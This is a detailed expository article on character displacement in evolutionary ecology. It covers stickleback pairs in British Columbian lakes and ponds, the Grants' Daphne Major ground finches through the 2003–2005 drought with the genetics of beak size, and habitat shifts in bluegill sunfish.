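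Anderson and Matute define sorting as a bias across many pairs of species. Pairs that became different enough while apart tend to coexist when they meet, while pairs that stayed too similar tend to fail. A pair may fail because each species keeps the other out of its territory, because one or both die out where they meet, or because the two interbreed until they merge. A single coexisting pair therefore cannot demonstrate sorting, because the evidence is the difference between successful and failed pairs.

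Many pairs of species that were too similar to coexist when they met have left little trace, so biologists studying the surviving pairs can overestimate how readily competitors for food evolve apart. The geneticist Alan Templeton described the same bias in studies of species that interbreed. If populations that readily mate with each other soon merge or die out, biologists will mostly find contacts between populations that avoid mating, and may wrongly conclude that contact caused the avoidance.

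Sorting alone can produce Brown and Wilson's pattern. Suppose a finch has beaks 9 millimetres long on one island, 10 on another and 12 on a third. A second finch, whose beak is 9 millimetres long everywhere, reaches all three islands but survives only on the third. Although no beak has changed since the two species met, they now differ by 3 millimetres where they live together and by an average of only half a millimetre where they live apart.

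One way to meet the third criterion is to show that the species are more extreme together than any population that lives alone. If no finch living apart from its competitor had a beak longer than 11 millimetres, for example, sorting would have difficulty explaining 12-millimetre beaks where the two species live together. Schluter and McPhail used this argument for their sticklebacks. It is not conclusive, because the extreme birds or fish might have come from a population that has since disappeared, so they also argued that the lakes had offered few chances for colonisation and few kinds of colonist.

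The distinction blurs when the filter acts on individuals. A population might contain birds with beaks from 8 to 14 millimetres long, and a rival might outcompete those with beaks under 10. The average beak gets longer, although no bird has a longer beak than before. Anderson and Matute count this as both processes, because the useful beaks already existed and the population has evolved.

Sorting and displacement both depend on similar species harming each other, so rejecting a null model of chance may provide evidence of competition but not of evolution. The difference between sorting and displacement was easy to miss partly because community ecologists usually treat species' traits as fixed and study which species can live together, whereas researchers on speciation study how the traits arose.

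### Showing that the species compete

Schluter and McPhail's sixth criterion requires evidence of competition between similar individuals. It can be met even if the two species have diverged so far that they no longer compete, as in Connell's "ghost of competition past", because the individuals tested need not be typical of either species today. A researcher could expose two groups to a competitor, one resembling the population before it diverged and one that has already diverged, and check whether the first group does worse. Schluter and McPhail also counted the maintenance of existing differences as character displacement. If competition still harms individuals that resemble the other species, researchers should be able to measure that harm now.

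Germain (2018) later proposed measuring competition directly, by comparing populations that live with a rival to populations that do not. If displacement has reduced competition, populations that have evolved alongside the rival should suffer less from it. The comparison could reveal changes that measurements of beaks or jaws would miss.

However, one species can harm another without competing with it for food. Two finch species might eat different seeds but share a predator, such as a hawk. If the first finch becomes more common, it feeds more hawks, which then kill more of the second. Removing the first finch would eventually reduce the number of hawks and allow the second to increase, just as if the two had been competing for seeds. Ecologists call this apparent competition. It could also make the finches diverge, for example if birds survived better by feeding away from places where the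 other species attracts hawks.

Competitors may also eat each other, which ecologists call intraguild predation. A large fish might eat the same plankton as a smaller species and also eat that species' young. If the smaller fish does better after the large one is gone, it may have gained food, safety or both. It might also move to another part of the lake to find food or to avoid being eaten. Both complications were possible in Schluter and McPhail's lakes, where trout prey on sticklebacks, and sticklebacks eat stickleback eggs and young.

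Counting survivors is therefore not enough to identify the cause. If the cause is food, the rival should make food scarcer and slow the survivors' growth, and adding food should reduce the harm. If the cause is a shared predator, keeping it out should remove the effect. A barrier that lets plankton through but separates the two fish would show how much harm remains when neither can eat the other.

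Schluter and McPhail also considered whether sticklebacks had diverged because hybrids between them did badly. They thought this unlikely because some of the largest differences were in the gill rakers, comb-like structures inside the fish that play no part in choosing a mate. They judged that the sticklebacks met the first four criteria. The fifth was only partly settled, and they still had no direct evidence that similar fish competed for food.

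## Sticklebacks in Canadian lakes and experimental ponds, from 1992

The threespine stickleback is a small sea fish that has repeatedly moved into fresh water. In southwestern British Columbia, most of the small lakes near the coast lay below sea level at the end of the last ice age. The land then rose, and by about 12,500 years ago it was cutting the lakes off from the sea, trapping sticklebacks in them. The differences between today's lake populations are therefore probably less than 13,000 years old. Biologists can breed sticklebacks by the thousand and put them in ponds, so Schluter could test by experiment what others had only inferred from finch beaks.

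### Lakes with one form and lakes with two

Most of the lakes have one kind of stickleback, which has an intermediate build and feeds both in open water and on the bottom. A few lakes have two. The limnetic form is small and slender, with a narrow mouth, and eats mainly plankton. The benthic form is larger and deeper-bodied, with a wide mouth, and picks insect larvae, snails and similar prey off plants and sediment. Limnetics also have longer, more numerous gill rakers, which help them strain small prey from the water. The two forms seldom interbreed, and biologists treat them as separate species.

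Schluter and McPhail compared five lakes that had both species with ten lakes of similar size that had one. They measured the length and depth of each fish's body, the width of its mouth, and the length and number of its gill rakers. They also examined the stomach contents of fish from all five two-species lakes and four of the others. Two neighbouring lakes on Texada Island, Paxton and Cranby, illustrate the pattern:

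| Population | Gill rakers (males) | Plankton in September diet | Bottom prey in September diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton limnetic | 23.0 | 75% | 13% |
| Cranby, living alone | 19.7 | 62% | 26% |
| Paxton benthic | 17.2 | 10% | 84% |

Diets in other lakes fit the pattern less closely. In Kwassin Lake, which has one stickleback species, plankton made up only 9% of the September diet. In spring, the limnetics of Priest Lake ate three times as much bottom prey as plankton.

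To test whether chance could explain the differences, Schluter and McPhail calculated how much two randomly chosen solitary populations would differ. After correction for body size, the gill rakers of males in such a pair would differ in length by a factor of about 1.16, whereas those of limnetics and benthics from the same lake differed by a factor of about 1.75. Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation, which met the first of the six criteria.

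The second criterion is that the differences have a genetic basis. Fish from several of the lakes kept their differences when researchers raised them on the same food. Among limnetics from Enos Lake, the heritability of gill raker length, or the share of its variation inherited from parents, was about 0.45. For the third criterion, which concerns species sorting, Schluter and McPhail relied mainly on evidence that the paired species were more extreme than any solitary population.

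The best evidence for the fourth criterion, that body shape should reflect diet, came from a single population. About 80% of the fish in Cranby Lake had eaten either almost entirely plankton or mostly bottom prey, and the plankton-eaters were smaller and had longer gill rakers. Enclosure experiments later supported the link. Schluter (2010) reports in *Resource Competition and Coevolution in Sticklebacks* that limnetics grew about twice as fast as benthics in open water, while benthics had a twofold advantage along the shore.

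Fish in the one-species lakes ate both kinds of food, so those lakes were not missing a habitat. This partly met the fifth criterion. The sixth, evidence that similar fish compete for food, would need experiments.

### Two invasions from the sea

McPhail suggested that the pairs arose because sticklebacks entered some lakes twice. The sea rose again about 11,500 years ago, to roughly 50 metres above its present level, and fell back about 500 years later. All the two-species lakes lie between 50 and 90 metres above present sea level, so marine fish could have reached them during this second rise, some 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first colonists.

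By then, the first colonists would have evolved the intermediate build of today's solitary fish. The newcomers ate plankton, as marine sticklebacks still do. On this account, the residents became benthics, while the newcomers kept their shape and only became smaller. Both outcomes were character displacement in Schluter and McPhail's sense, because newcomers with a small lake to themselves would normally have become intermediate.

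The order of arrival was partly a guess, based on the finding that limnetic eggs tolerate salt water better than benthic eggs, as expected if limnetics had left the sea more recently. Schluter and McPhail also considered whether one population had split in two within each lake. They thought this less likely, partly because it did not easily explain why most similar lakes have only one species.

Genetic studies since then indicate that the pairs have several separate origins. According to Schluter, the limnetics in one lake are not the closest relatives of the limnetics in another, and the same is true of benthics. The same two forms are very unlikely to have arisen together so many times by chance. A 2008 paper listed by the Schluter lab describes another pair, in Little Quarry Lake, which researchers discovered using ecological predictions.

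The history of the invasions is less certain. *Admixture between Ancient Lineages, Selection, and the Formation of Sympatric Stickleback Species-Pairs*, a 2019 genetic study, calls the origins of the pairs unclear and notes that biologists have rarely, if ever, tested the double-invasion model. The model assumes that both waves of colonists came from one uniform marine stock. If they came from lineages that had already diverged, some of the differences between limnetics and benthics could be older than the lakes.

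### Adding a competitor to half a pond

In the summer of 1993, Schluter (1994) tried to recreate the start of a second invasion. He used two ponds at the University of British Columbia, each 23 metres square and up to 3 metres deep, with plants and invertebrates from Paxton Lake. A plastic sheet divided each pond in half. Schluter put 1,800 young fish of Cranby stock into each half to represent the residents, then added 1,200 Paxton limnetics to one randomly chosen half of each pond. If competition drives divergence, the limnetics should harm most the Cranby fish that resemble them.

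Fish with extreme builds are rare in Cranby Lake, so Schluter bred more of them. A third of the Cranby stock had two Cranby parents, a third had one Cranby and one benthic parent, and a third had one Cranby and one limnetic parent. Diet can alter the growth of some feeding structures, such as the mouth. Schluter therefore ranked the fish from benthic-like to limnetic-like by their armour and number of gill rakers, which diet does not affect.

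After three months he removed all the fish and measured 60 to 70 of the Cranby stock from each half. The last row of the table uses his fitted growth slopes to compare the average limnetic cross with the average benthic cross.

| Cranby stock | Pond 1, with limnetics | Pond 1, without | Pond 2, with limnetics | Pond 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of 1,800 | about 710 | 751 | about 680 | 403 |
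| Growth in 90 days (mm) | 48.0 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 50.7 |
| Growth deficit of limnetic crosses | 4% | 1% | 8% | 1% |

Without limnetics present, a fish's build made almost no difference to its growth. With them present, the fish that most resembled them grew more slowly, and this effect gradually weakened as the resemblance decreased. Stomach contents supported competition for food as the explanation. The limnetics ate almost nothing but small crustaceans such as water fleas, and the limnetic-like Cranby fish ate more of these than the benthic-like fish did.

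The evidence from survival was much weaker. Limnetic-like fish tended to survive less well beside limnetics in the second pond, but the effect was not clear across both ponds. The limnetics also did not consistently reduce the number of Cranby survivors, and in the second pond more survived with them than without. The case for selection therefore depends on growth. Larger sticklebacks are likely to have an advantage because body size in fish affects winter survival, the timing of breeding and the number of eggs. However, Schluter did not follow these fish long enough to count their offspring.

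He did estimate how fast they might evolve. If fitness is proportional to growth, selection as strong as in the first pond could produce the present difference between limnetics and benthics in about 500 generations, or 500 years. The pairs have had about 11,000 years to diverge. The calculation assumes that selection stays that strong, although competition should weaken as the species diverge.

Sticklebacks can evolve quickly in a new lake. In 2011, biologists released 3,047 marine sticklebacks into Scout Lake in Alaska, after poisoning the lake to remove an invasive fish. *Rare jackpot individuals drive rapid adaptation in Threespine Stickleback*, a genetic study from 2026, follows the population over its first nine years. The fish adapted to fresh water without a rival stickleback species, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly competition drives evolution. As its title indicates,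 their rapid adaptation depended on a few unusual individuals, which a smaller group of founders might not have included.

### Objections to the design

The experiment drew criticism within months. *When Rigor Meets Reality* (Roush, 1995) describes a dispute in *Science* between Schluter and three ecologists, Joseph Bernardo, William Resetarits and Arthur Dunham. They mainly objected that the halves with limnetics started with 3,000 fish and the others with 1,800, so crowding might have harmed limnetic-like fish whatever kind of stickleback Schluter had added. Resetarits, who called it "a very bad experiment", thought an equal number of extra Cranby fish should have gone into the other halves.

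Schluter conceded that he had not strictly ruled out an effect of density, but replied that the critics' design would not have revealed anything about selection pressures. His choice had some merit, since a species that invades a lake does add to the number of fish there. But the objection was serious, especially for the second pond, which had the larger growth deficit. By the end, the half of that pond with limnetics held 1,136 fish and the other half held 403.

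The critics also objected to the hybrids, which gave the Cranby stock more genetic variety than a natural population would have. Schluter answered that without them he would have needed far more fish and ponds. The objection to the hybrids seems weaker, because both halves of each pond received the same mixture, so the hybrids cannot by themselves explain why the halves differed. They do make it harder to say how strong selection would be in a wild population.

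Other biologists defended the work. Peter Grant told Roush that it had shown the effect the theory predicts and drew on 30 years of knowledge of the fish in nature. In letters to *Science*, Blaustein and David Reznick objected to Roush's article, which had also reported criticism of Blaustein's research on frogs. Reznick thought the density and hybrid questions deserved open debate, but that Schluter had "made the right decisions". These responses did not settle whether the kind of competitor mattered or only the number of fish.

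### Changing the kind of competitor

Schluter answered that question in an experiment he published in 2003. He again used intermediate fish, but this time he put a competitor in every half-pond, either limnetics or benthics, and kept the total number of fish the same. Schluter reports that limnetics harmed limnetic-like fish most and benthics harmed benthic-like fish most. Crowding alone could not have produced this result. Because every half had a competitor, the experiment could not show whether limnetics or benthics were more harmful overall.

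The result also supports an assumption behind most models of character displacement, that the direction of selection depends on the rival's traits. As one species evolves, it changes which members of the other do best.

Jonathan Pritchard and Schluter had meanwhile looked for Connell's ghost of competition past, using living fish as substitutes for the ancestors of the present species. In an experiment published in 2001, they put plankton-eating marine sticklebacks in ponds with either solitary intermediate fish or benthics. The intermediates represented the residents before they diverged, and the benthics represented them afterwards. The marine fish grew faster beside the benthics, as expected if divergence had reduced competition. The comparison depends on how well the living fish represent those ancestors, and today's solitary fish have themselves evolved for thousands of years.

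Together, the experiments provided the evidence of competition that was missing in 1992. They lasted seven to twelve weeks, within a single generation, so they measured how competition selects among sticklebacks but did not show a population evolving in response. The evidence for that evolution is still indirect and comes from the heritability of the traits and the pattern across the lakes.

### What predators contribute

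Limnetics and benthics also face different predators. Trout and diving birds, which swallow sticklebacks whole, are the main danger in open water. Near the shore, dragonfly larvae and other insects seize young fish and chew or suck them. Bony plates and spines make a stickleback harder to swallow, but may give an insect something to grip. Limnetics have more of this armour than benthics.

Competition could have separated the two species by habitat first, and their armour could then have changed as each adapted to its new predators. Schluter considered this possibility, but thought two findings pointed to a larger role for predators. One was that solitary sticklebacks, which have an intermediate diet, are as heavily armoured as limnetics. Perhaps benthics need less armour because trout and birds hunt limnetics instead. This explanation holds only if one-species and two-species lakes otherwise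 have similar predators, which nobody had confirmed.

The other finding came from a 2003 experiment by Howard Rundle, Steven Vamosi and Schluter. They gave intermediate fish either limnetic or benthic competitors, as before, but removed many predatory insects from some ponds and added trout and extra insects to others. In the ponds with added predators, more sticklebacks died and competition was weaker, yet selection for divergence was stronger.

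This can happen because selection depends on how unequally a rival harms different fish, not on the total harm. Suppose a competitor slows the growth of limnetic-like fish by 10% and benthic-like fish by 8%. If predators reduce the number of competitors, those figures might fall to 6% and 1%. Competition is then milder for both, but the advantage of being benthic-like has grown from two percentage points to five.

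Roesti and colleagues (2023), in *Species divergence under competition and shared predation*, studied sticklebacks alongside a competitor that is not a stickleback, the bottom-dwelling prickly sculpin. They compared lakes where the two species live together with lakes where they live apart, all of which also held trout. Where the two species met, sticklebacks had evolved stronger defences against predators and sculpin weaker ones. Sticklebacks had also changed more in diet and habitat, accounting for most of the shift. The researchers concluded that this one-sided displacement had exposed sticklebacks to more predation and sculpin to less. Competition therefore seems to have led to the changes in defences.

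Sculpin may help new stickleback species form, as well as affect the sticklebacks' diet. AlphaGalileo's *A spark of evolution* (2025) reports a test of this idea in the university's ponds. According to FISHBIO's *Stickleback fish show how neighboring species can ignite evolution*, sculpin drive sticklebacks towards open water, and populations that had diverged more in body shape and in their genomes were less inclined to mate with each other. Competition may not be the only reason for the move. Papers from 2012 and 2015 in the Schluter lab's list attribute evolutionary shifts in sticklebacks to intraguild predation, in which a species eats its competitors.

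### The collapse in Enos Lake

Enos Lake still had two distinct species when Schluter and McPhail sampled it in 1988. That September, plankton made up 83% of the limnetics' diet and 4% of the benthics'. By 2006, Taylor and colleagues had published *Speciation in reverse*, which presented morphological and genetic evidence that the two species had interbred until they merged into a hybrid population.

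The most common explanation is the arrival of the American signal crayfish at about the same time. *Speciation Reversal in European Whitefish* describes how the crayfish may have changed where the sticklebacks lived, what they ate or how they mated. Nobody has established that the crayfish was responsible, or which of these changes mattered.

The whitefish in that paper's title are a clearer example of how a new species can undo a divergence. In the Pasvik river system of northern Europe, two forms of whitefish used different habitats until a competitor, the vendace, invaded. The vendace displaced one form into the other's habitat, and the two forms began to hybridise.

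A genetic difference can thus be less permanent than it looks. The Enos Lake pair had probably existed for thousands of years, but merged within about two decades. In 1992, Schluter and McPhail wrote that natural selection was still keeping such species apart, and that about 1% of adult fish were hybrids. *Inferring the evolution of reproductive isolation* notes that hybrids feed and grow poorly in lakes where the pairs survive. If a change in the lake removes that disadvantage, or makes the two species more likely to interbreed, hybrids can become common enough to erase the difference.

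Limnetics and benthics could merge only because they could still produce fertile young together. If two species that cannot interbreed lost the separate food supplies that had kept them apart, they would compete again, and one might exclude the other.

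## Darwin's finches on Daphne Major, 1973 to the present

Peter and Rosemary Grant went further than the pond experiments by following competing species in the wild from one generation to the next. They had been studying the finches on Daphne Major, an island of about a third of a square kilometre, for nine years when a larger competitor settled there. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) describes how, 22 years later, a drought struck and the medium ground finch evolved a smaller beak in a single generation.

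### Daphne before the competitor

Fieldwork on Daphne began in 1973 and ended in 2012. The researchers caught finches in nets, measured them and put coloured rings on their legs so they could later record what each bird ate and whether it was still alive. In the early years, as Boag and Grant describe, they also counted the seeds in 50 randomly placed one-metre-square plots.

Two species lived on the island throughout, the medium ground finch (about 18 grams) and the cactus finch (about 20 grams). The project began partly to test Lack's idea that Daphne's medium ground finches were small because they had no smaller competitor.

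In 1977 only 24 millimetres of rain fell. Medium ground finches prefer small seeds when these are plentiful, but as the small seeds ran out, the birds turned to caltrop (*Tribulus cistoides*). Its seeds lie inside hard, woody segments about 8 millimetres long, which only finches with large beaks can open. Caltrop rose from 17% of the birds' diet early in the year to about 30% in June. Most of the finches died, and those with small beaks died at the highest rate.

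The next generation had larger beaks. According to BSCS's *Natural Selection Evidence Statement Cards* (2024), a set of teaching materials, the most common beak depth among young medium ground finches was 8.8 millimetres in 1976 and 9.8 in 1978. By 1984, Boag and Grant thought dry years favoured larger birds and wet years smaller ones.

### A larger finch settles

A few large ground finches, which weigh about 30 grams, had visited Daphne in dry seasons without breeding. In late 1982, two females and three males stayed and bred at the start of an exceptionally strong El Niño that brought 1,359 millimetres of rain.

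Their numbers grew slowly at first, partly because the wet 1980s favoured birds that could eat small seeds, as National Geographic's *A Career Among The Finches* explains. More immigrants arrived, and by 2003 there were about 354 birds. They ate mainly *Tribulus*, which was only a small part of the medium ground finches' diet. The table gives the share of *Tribulus* in each species' diet from January to March.

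| Year | Medium ground finch | Large ground finch |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 17% | – |
| 1985 | 20% | 82% |
| 1989 | 16% | 82% |
| 2004 | 8% | 69% |

The overlap mattered most to medium ground finches with large beaks, which had survived the 1977 drought by eating *Tribulus*. They take about three times as long as a large ground finch to get at a seed. The larger species also drives them away from the fruits, and eats so many that a medium ground finch uses more energy searching for the rest than it gets from the seeds. The smallest medium ground finches never try to open the fruits, so the overlap affected them little.

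In a day, one large ground finch eats enough *Tribulus* seeds to feed two medium ground finches. If medium ground finches ate nothing else, the competition coefficient for the larger species' effect on them would be about 2. For medium ground finches that lived on small seeds, which large ground finches seldom ate, it would be close to zero. A single coefficient for the whole population leaves out this variation. A competitor can change the average beak because it affects some birds more than others.

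### The drought of 2003 to 2005

Only 16 millimetres of rain fell on Daphne in 2003 and 25 in 2004, and neither the large nor the medium ground finch bred in either year. At the start of 2004, the island had about 150 of the large finches and 235 of the medium. The two populations weighed about the same in total, and their numbers were closer than at any other time in the study.

The two species together used up most of the *Tribulus* seeds. In the 1970s, researchers watched eight large ground finches feed for 200 to 300 seconds each, and every bird took seeds from 9 to 22 woody segments. In 2004 they watched at least 90 birds for the same length of time, and none got seeds from more than two. Cactus seeds, the main alternative for both species, were also scarce.

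By 2005, 83 medium ground finches remained, a loss of about 65% in a year. The large ground finches had fallen by more than 90%, to four females and nine males. The cactus finches were down to 50. Both the medium ground finch and the cactus finch were at their lowest numbers since the study began.

Starvation is the likely cause, since the researchers found 23 large and 45 medium ground finches dead, all with empty stomachs. In an interview that Sridhar (2017) published as *Revisiting Grant and Grant 2006*, the Grants addressed the possibility that some of the missing birds were alive but overlooked. They said that when they returned in 2006, they found no ringed birds that the 2005 census had missed.

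The medium ground finches that survived had smaller beaks, on average, than those that died. Grant and Grant think the smallest birds escaped starvation by eating the tiny seeds of two other plants, though each seed provides little energy. Nobody saw them do this during the drought, but two small ground finches, a species that specialises in such seeds, were on the island in 2004 and both survived.

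The shift therefore came about because finches with larger beaks starved more often, and the survivors produced the next generation. Individual birds did not grow smaller beaks or learn a new way to feed.

The large ground finch was the better competitor for *Tribulus*, but it came closer to disappearing from Daphne than the species it had displaced. Only four of 36 measured males and one of 38 measured females survived. The surviving males did not differ detectably from the males that died in any of six measurements. Probably no member of the species had a beak small enough to live on the remaining food.

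### The same rainfall with and without the competitor

Grant and Grant compared the 2004 drought with the one in 1977, when the larger species was almost absent. The table gives selection differentials for overall beak size, in standard deviations. Each differential is the survivors' mean minus the mean before selection, so a positive number means birds with larger beaks survived better.

| | 1977 | 2004 |
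|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 24 mm | 25 mm |
| Large ground finches | 2 to 14 visitors | about 150 residents |
| Medium ground finches measured | 219 | 71 |
| Selection differential, males | +0.80 | −1.02 |
| Selection differential, females | +0.74 | −0.92 |

This reversal is the strongest evidence that the competitor caused the change. The island, its plant species and the annual rainfall were the same in both droughts, whereas differences between islands complicated the 1985 comparison. Species sorting is not a plausible explanation, because the medium ground finches already lived on Daphne, where the Grants recorded their beaks changing.

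Bird counts also suggest that large ground finches ate most of the *Tribulus*. This estimate assumes that each large ground finch needs twice as much food as a medium one, and that each species eats *Tribulus* in proportion to its share of that species' diet. Even if medium ground finches had kept eating as much *Tribulus* as in 1985, the 150 large ground finches would have eaten about four fifths of the two species' total. The estimate is rough because it treats the share of feeding observations as a share of food.

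The main weakness is that 1977 and 2004 differed in other ways. The finches had bred in 1976, whereas 2004 followed another very dry year. The Grants told the Galapagos Conservation Trust that the later drought lasted two and a half years. Perhaps a drought that long would have exhausted the *Tribulus* even without large ground finches, leaving only the small seeds that favour small beaks.

Food supply alone can select for smaller beaks, as it did on Daphne after the El Niño of 1982–83, when small seeds became common and large ones scarce. Selection was weaker then than in 2004, and there were at most 24 large ground finches on the island. Grant and Grant argue that no unusual rainfall before 2004 had changed the mix of seeds in this way, but they had not measured the food supply. Researchers had sampled the seeds every year from 1976 to 1991, and in the 2016 interview the Grants said it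 would have helped to sample them before, during and after the drought.

The small sample leaves the exact strength of selection more uncertain than its direction. If beak size had not affected survival, the probability of a difference as large as the one observed would have been less than one in 1,000 for the 47 males and less than one in 20 for the 24 females. But measuring more birds would not have shown how often a larger competitor has this effect, because the comparison comes from a single island, with one drought when the competitor was present and one when it was absent. Grant and Grant called for replicated experiments to establish definitively that competition was the cause.

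### From survivors to offspring

Selection changes the average beak size of the birds that survive. Whether the next generation also changes depends on heritability, the share of trait variation that offspring inherit from their parents. If differences in beak size came entirely from what the birds ate while growing, the deaths of large-beaked birds would not change beak size in the next generation.

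The breeder's equation combines the two:

R = h² × S

R is the response, meaning the change in the average from one generation to the next before selection acts again. S is the selection differential, and h² is heritability. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* illustrates the equation with an experiment on maize in Illinois. In 1897 the maize had an average oil content of 4.78%. The breeders chose 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, and the plants' offspring averaged 5.1%. S was therefore 0.42 percentage points and R was 0.32, which gives a heritability of 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. Biologists call a figure obtained this way a realised heritability.

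The same calculation works for the finches. The selection differentials for beak size were −1.02 in males and −0.92 in females. Both parents contribute equally to their offspring, so the relevant figure is the average, −0.97. The Grants delayed publication until they could measure the birds that hatched in 2005, whose beaks were 0.70 standard deviations smaller than the average before the drought. Dividing the response by the differential gives:

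h² = −0.70/−0.97 ≈ 0.72

Grant and Grant made the calculation in the other direction, using a heritability estimate from their earlier work on related birds. They multiplied the ends of its 95% confidence interval by the average differential, which predicted a fall of between 0.66 and 1.00 standard deviations. The observed fall was 0.70. This agreement was notable because biologists studying wild animals have often measured strong selection without finding the response that the equation predicts.

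It may also be inexact, because the differential for females seems too large. About 54% of the measured females survived. Even if every survivor had a smaller beak than every female that died, the mean of a bell-shaped distribution would have fallen by only about 0.74 standard deviations, not 0.92. For males, the equivalent maximum is 1.08, so the published figure of 1.02 would require almost perfect sorting by beak size. This may be because the published figures compare the survivors with the birds that died, rather than with the whole population before the drought.

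In 2016 the geneticist Sangeet Lamichhaney, the Grants and other colleagues reported a smaller differential of −0.66 for the two sexes combined, in a paper discussed in Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*. Even with a heritability of 1, that differential would produce a fall of only 0.66, slightly less than the 0.70 observed. Sampling error could explain the gap, as could the effects of food supply and crowding on young birds' growth, to which Grant and Grant attributed a small part of the change. The choice of differential affects the realised heritability of 0.72 but not the evidence that beaks evolved to be smaller.

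### The genes behind the shift

The 2016 paper identified part of the inherited difference. The researchers compared the genomes of small, medium and large species of ground finch and tree finch. One stretch of DNA, about 525,000 letters long, differed most consistently between birds of different sizes. It contains four genes, any of which might be responsible for the effect on beaks. One of them, *HMGA2*, influences body size in mice and height in humans.

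The region comes in two main versions, called L and S for large and small beaks. Each bird inherits one copy from each parent. In a sample of 133 medium ground finches, birds with two L copies tended to have the largest beaks and those with two S copies the smallest. Differences in this region accounted for 27% of the variation in beak size.

The researchers then tested 71 medium ground finches that had lived through the start of the drought. The statistics they published imply the following numbers:

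| Copies inherited | Birds | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and S | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| L and S | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| L and L | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The selection coefficient against birds with two L copies was 0.59, meaning they were 59% less likely to survive than birds with two S copies. (The total of 37 survivors does not match the 2006 paper, whose percentages imply 29 out of 71.) Among birds with at least one L copy, those with smaller beaks survived better than others with the same copies, which suggests that the region affected survival through its effect on beaks. The change in the frequencies of L and S explained about 30% of the shift in beak size caused by selection, so most of the shift must have had other causes, including other genes.

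A larger study, *Community-wide genome sequencing reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution* (Enbody, Sendell-Price and colleagues, 2023), analysed the genomes of 3,955 finches from Daphne and found six regions of DNA that together explained 45% of the variation in the medium ground finch's beak size. In an earlier version of the study, *Large effect loci have a prominent role in Darwin's finch evolution*, the S variant of the *HMGA2* region rose from 50% of copies in 2004 to 63% in 2005. Three regions combined predicted survival better than *HMGA2* alone. The estimated selection coefficient for *HMGA2* was 0.49, somewhat lower than the 2016 estimate but still very high for a wild population.

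In *A supergene and genomic mosaicism are associated with phenotypic evolution*, Sebastianelli Arbelaez, Enbody and colleagues (2026) estimate that the S and L versions separated 900,000 to 1.1 million years ago, early in the history of Darwin's finches, so the birds did not have to wait for a useful mutation. The team also found that the same region helps to separate small and large tree finches. One population of tree finches in the western Galápagos has a beak about 25% larger than the small tree finch's, although *HMGA2* is the main genetic difference between the two outside the sex chromosomes.

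Some of the medium ground finches' S copies probably came from small ground finches, which occasionally reach Daphne and breed with them. In the 2023 study, medium ground finches that carried the S version were more likely to have small ground finch ancestry. Interbreeding could therefore also have contributed to the young birds' smaller beaks. But the S version became much more common between 2004 and 2005, and the deaths better explain that sudden increase, because interbreeding usually adds genes to a population gradually and no birds were breeding until the drought ended.

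### After the drought

After the 1977 drought, the medium ground finches' beaks had gradually returned to their earlier size. This time, the Grants said in their interview with Sridhar, the average stayed small until fieldwork ended in 2012. Both species recovered in number, the medium ground finch more strongly. BSCS reports about 50 breeding pairs of large ground finches in 2010–2012, compared with no more than 30 in any earlier year. The two species were therefore living together again in larger numbers, and the difference in their beak sizes had lasted at least seven years.

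The Grants offered two explanations for why the beaks stayed small. Medium ground finches were breeding occasionally with both small ground finches and cactus finches, and the effects of this interbreeding on beak size roughly cancelled out. A new group of finches, which the Grants call the Big Birds, had also begun to eat the large seeds.

The Big Birds descend from an unusually large male that reached Daphne in 1981 and bred with a medium ground finch. The Grants first thought he was a hybrid of the medium ground finch and the cactus finch, but *Spatiotemporal variations in retrovirus-host interactions among Darwin's finches*, a later genetic study, lists the lineage as a cross between the medium ground finch and *Geospiza conirostris*, the Española cactus finch. Only two of his descendants, a brother and sister, survived the drought. They bred with each other, and their descendants bred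 only among themselves. Big Birds are between medium and large ground finches in size, and eat large seeds, small seeds and cactus. According to the Grants, the loss of large-beaked medium ground finches reduced the competition the Big Birds faced. If so, food that the medium ground finches had given up helped the Big Birds establish themselves, which may have made it harder for the medium ground finches to go back to eating it.

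Meanwhile, medium ground finches and cactus finches were becoming more alike, so living together did not make every pair of finch species on Daphne diverge. Their beak lengths did not overlap in 1973 but overlapped considerably by 2012, according to a review of the Grants' 2014 book *40 Years of Evolution*. Hybridisation was partly responsible. The Linnean Society's *Icons of Evolution* (2024) describes the two species as about 1.5 times more similar in 2012 than in the 1980s, in both their genes and their bodies.

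Daphne is also unusual. *The terroir of the finch*, a 2022 study, describes it as much drier and more sparsely vegetated than the other sites it covers. Its finch population is so small that a few immigrants or one severe drought can have a large effect, and the review of the Grants' book raises the question of whether the same forces would operate in a much larger one. People almost certainly brought *Tribulus*, the plant the finches competed over, to the islands after Europeans reached them, and without it the large ground finch would probably not have persisted on Daphne.

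## Sunfish, toads and lizards that changed habitat or diet, 1976 to 2024

The medium ground finches on Daphne came to have smaller beaks mainly because so many birds starved. Animals that can move to another habitat, or grow a different body when their food changes, may respond to a competitor faster and with fewer deaths.

### Sunfish that left the weeds

The bluegill, a freshwater sunfish, feeds on fairly large prey among the water plants when it lives in a small pond without competitors. When green sunfish are present, it moves into open water and eats smaller prey that it likes less. To find out why, Werner and Hall (1977), in *Competition and Habitat Shift in Two Sunfishes (Centrarchidae)*, confined the two species to patches of vegetation, separately and together.

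In the shared patches, green sunfish survived better, grew faster and had more food in their stomachs than bluegills. Bluegills grew more slowly when green sunfish were present, but green sunfish grew as well with bluegills as without them. Among the plants, the competition coefficient based on growth was substantial for the effect of green sunfish on bluegills and close to zero for the reverse.

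When the two species were confined together, neither changed its diet, and their diets overlapped by 70%. In an earlier experiment, published in 1976, the fish could choose where to live, and their diets overlapped by only 44%. The bluegills therefore seem to have avoided competition mainly by moving to another habitat. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is approximate.

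Bluegills could take refuge in open water because green sunfish have less of an advantage there. Green sunfish wait for prey to come within reach and can eat prey of many sizes, which works well among plants. Open water has few large prey, and bluegills handle small prey more efficiently. Werner and Hall also describe green sunfish as more aggressive but more restricted in where they live. Bluegills lost the best habitat but could still feed in open water, although the food there was poorer. Individual bluegills could make this move within their lifetimes, and could presumably return if the green sunfish disappeared.

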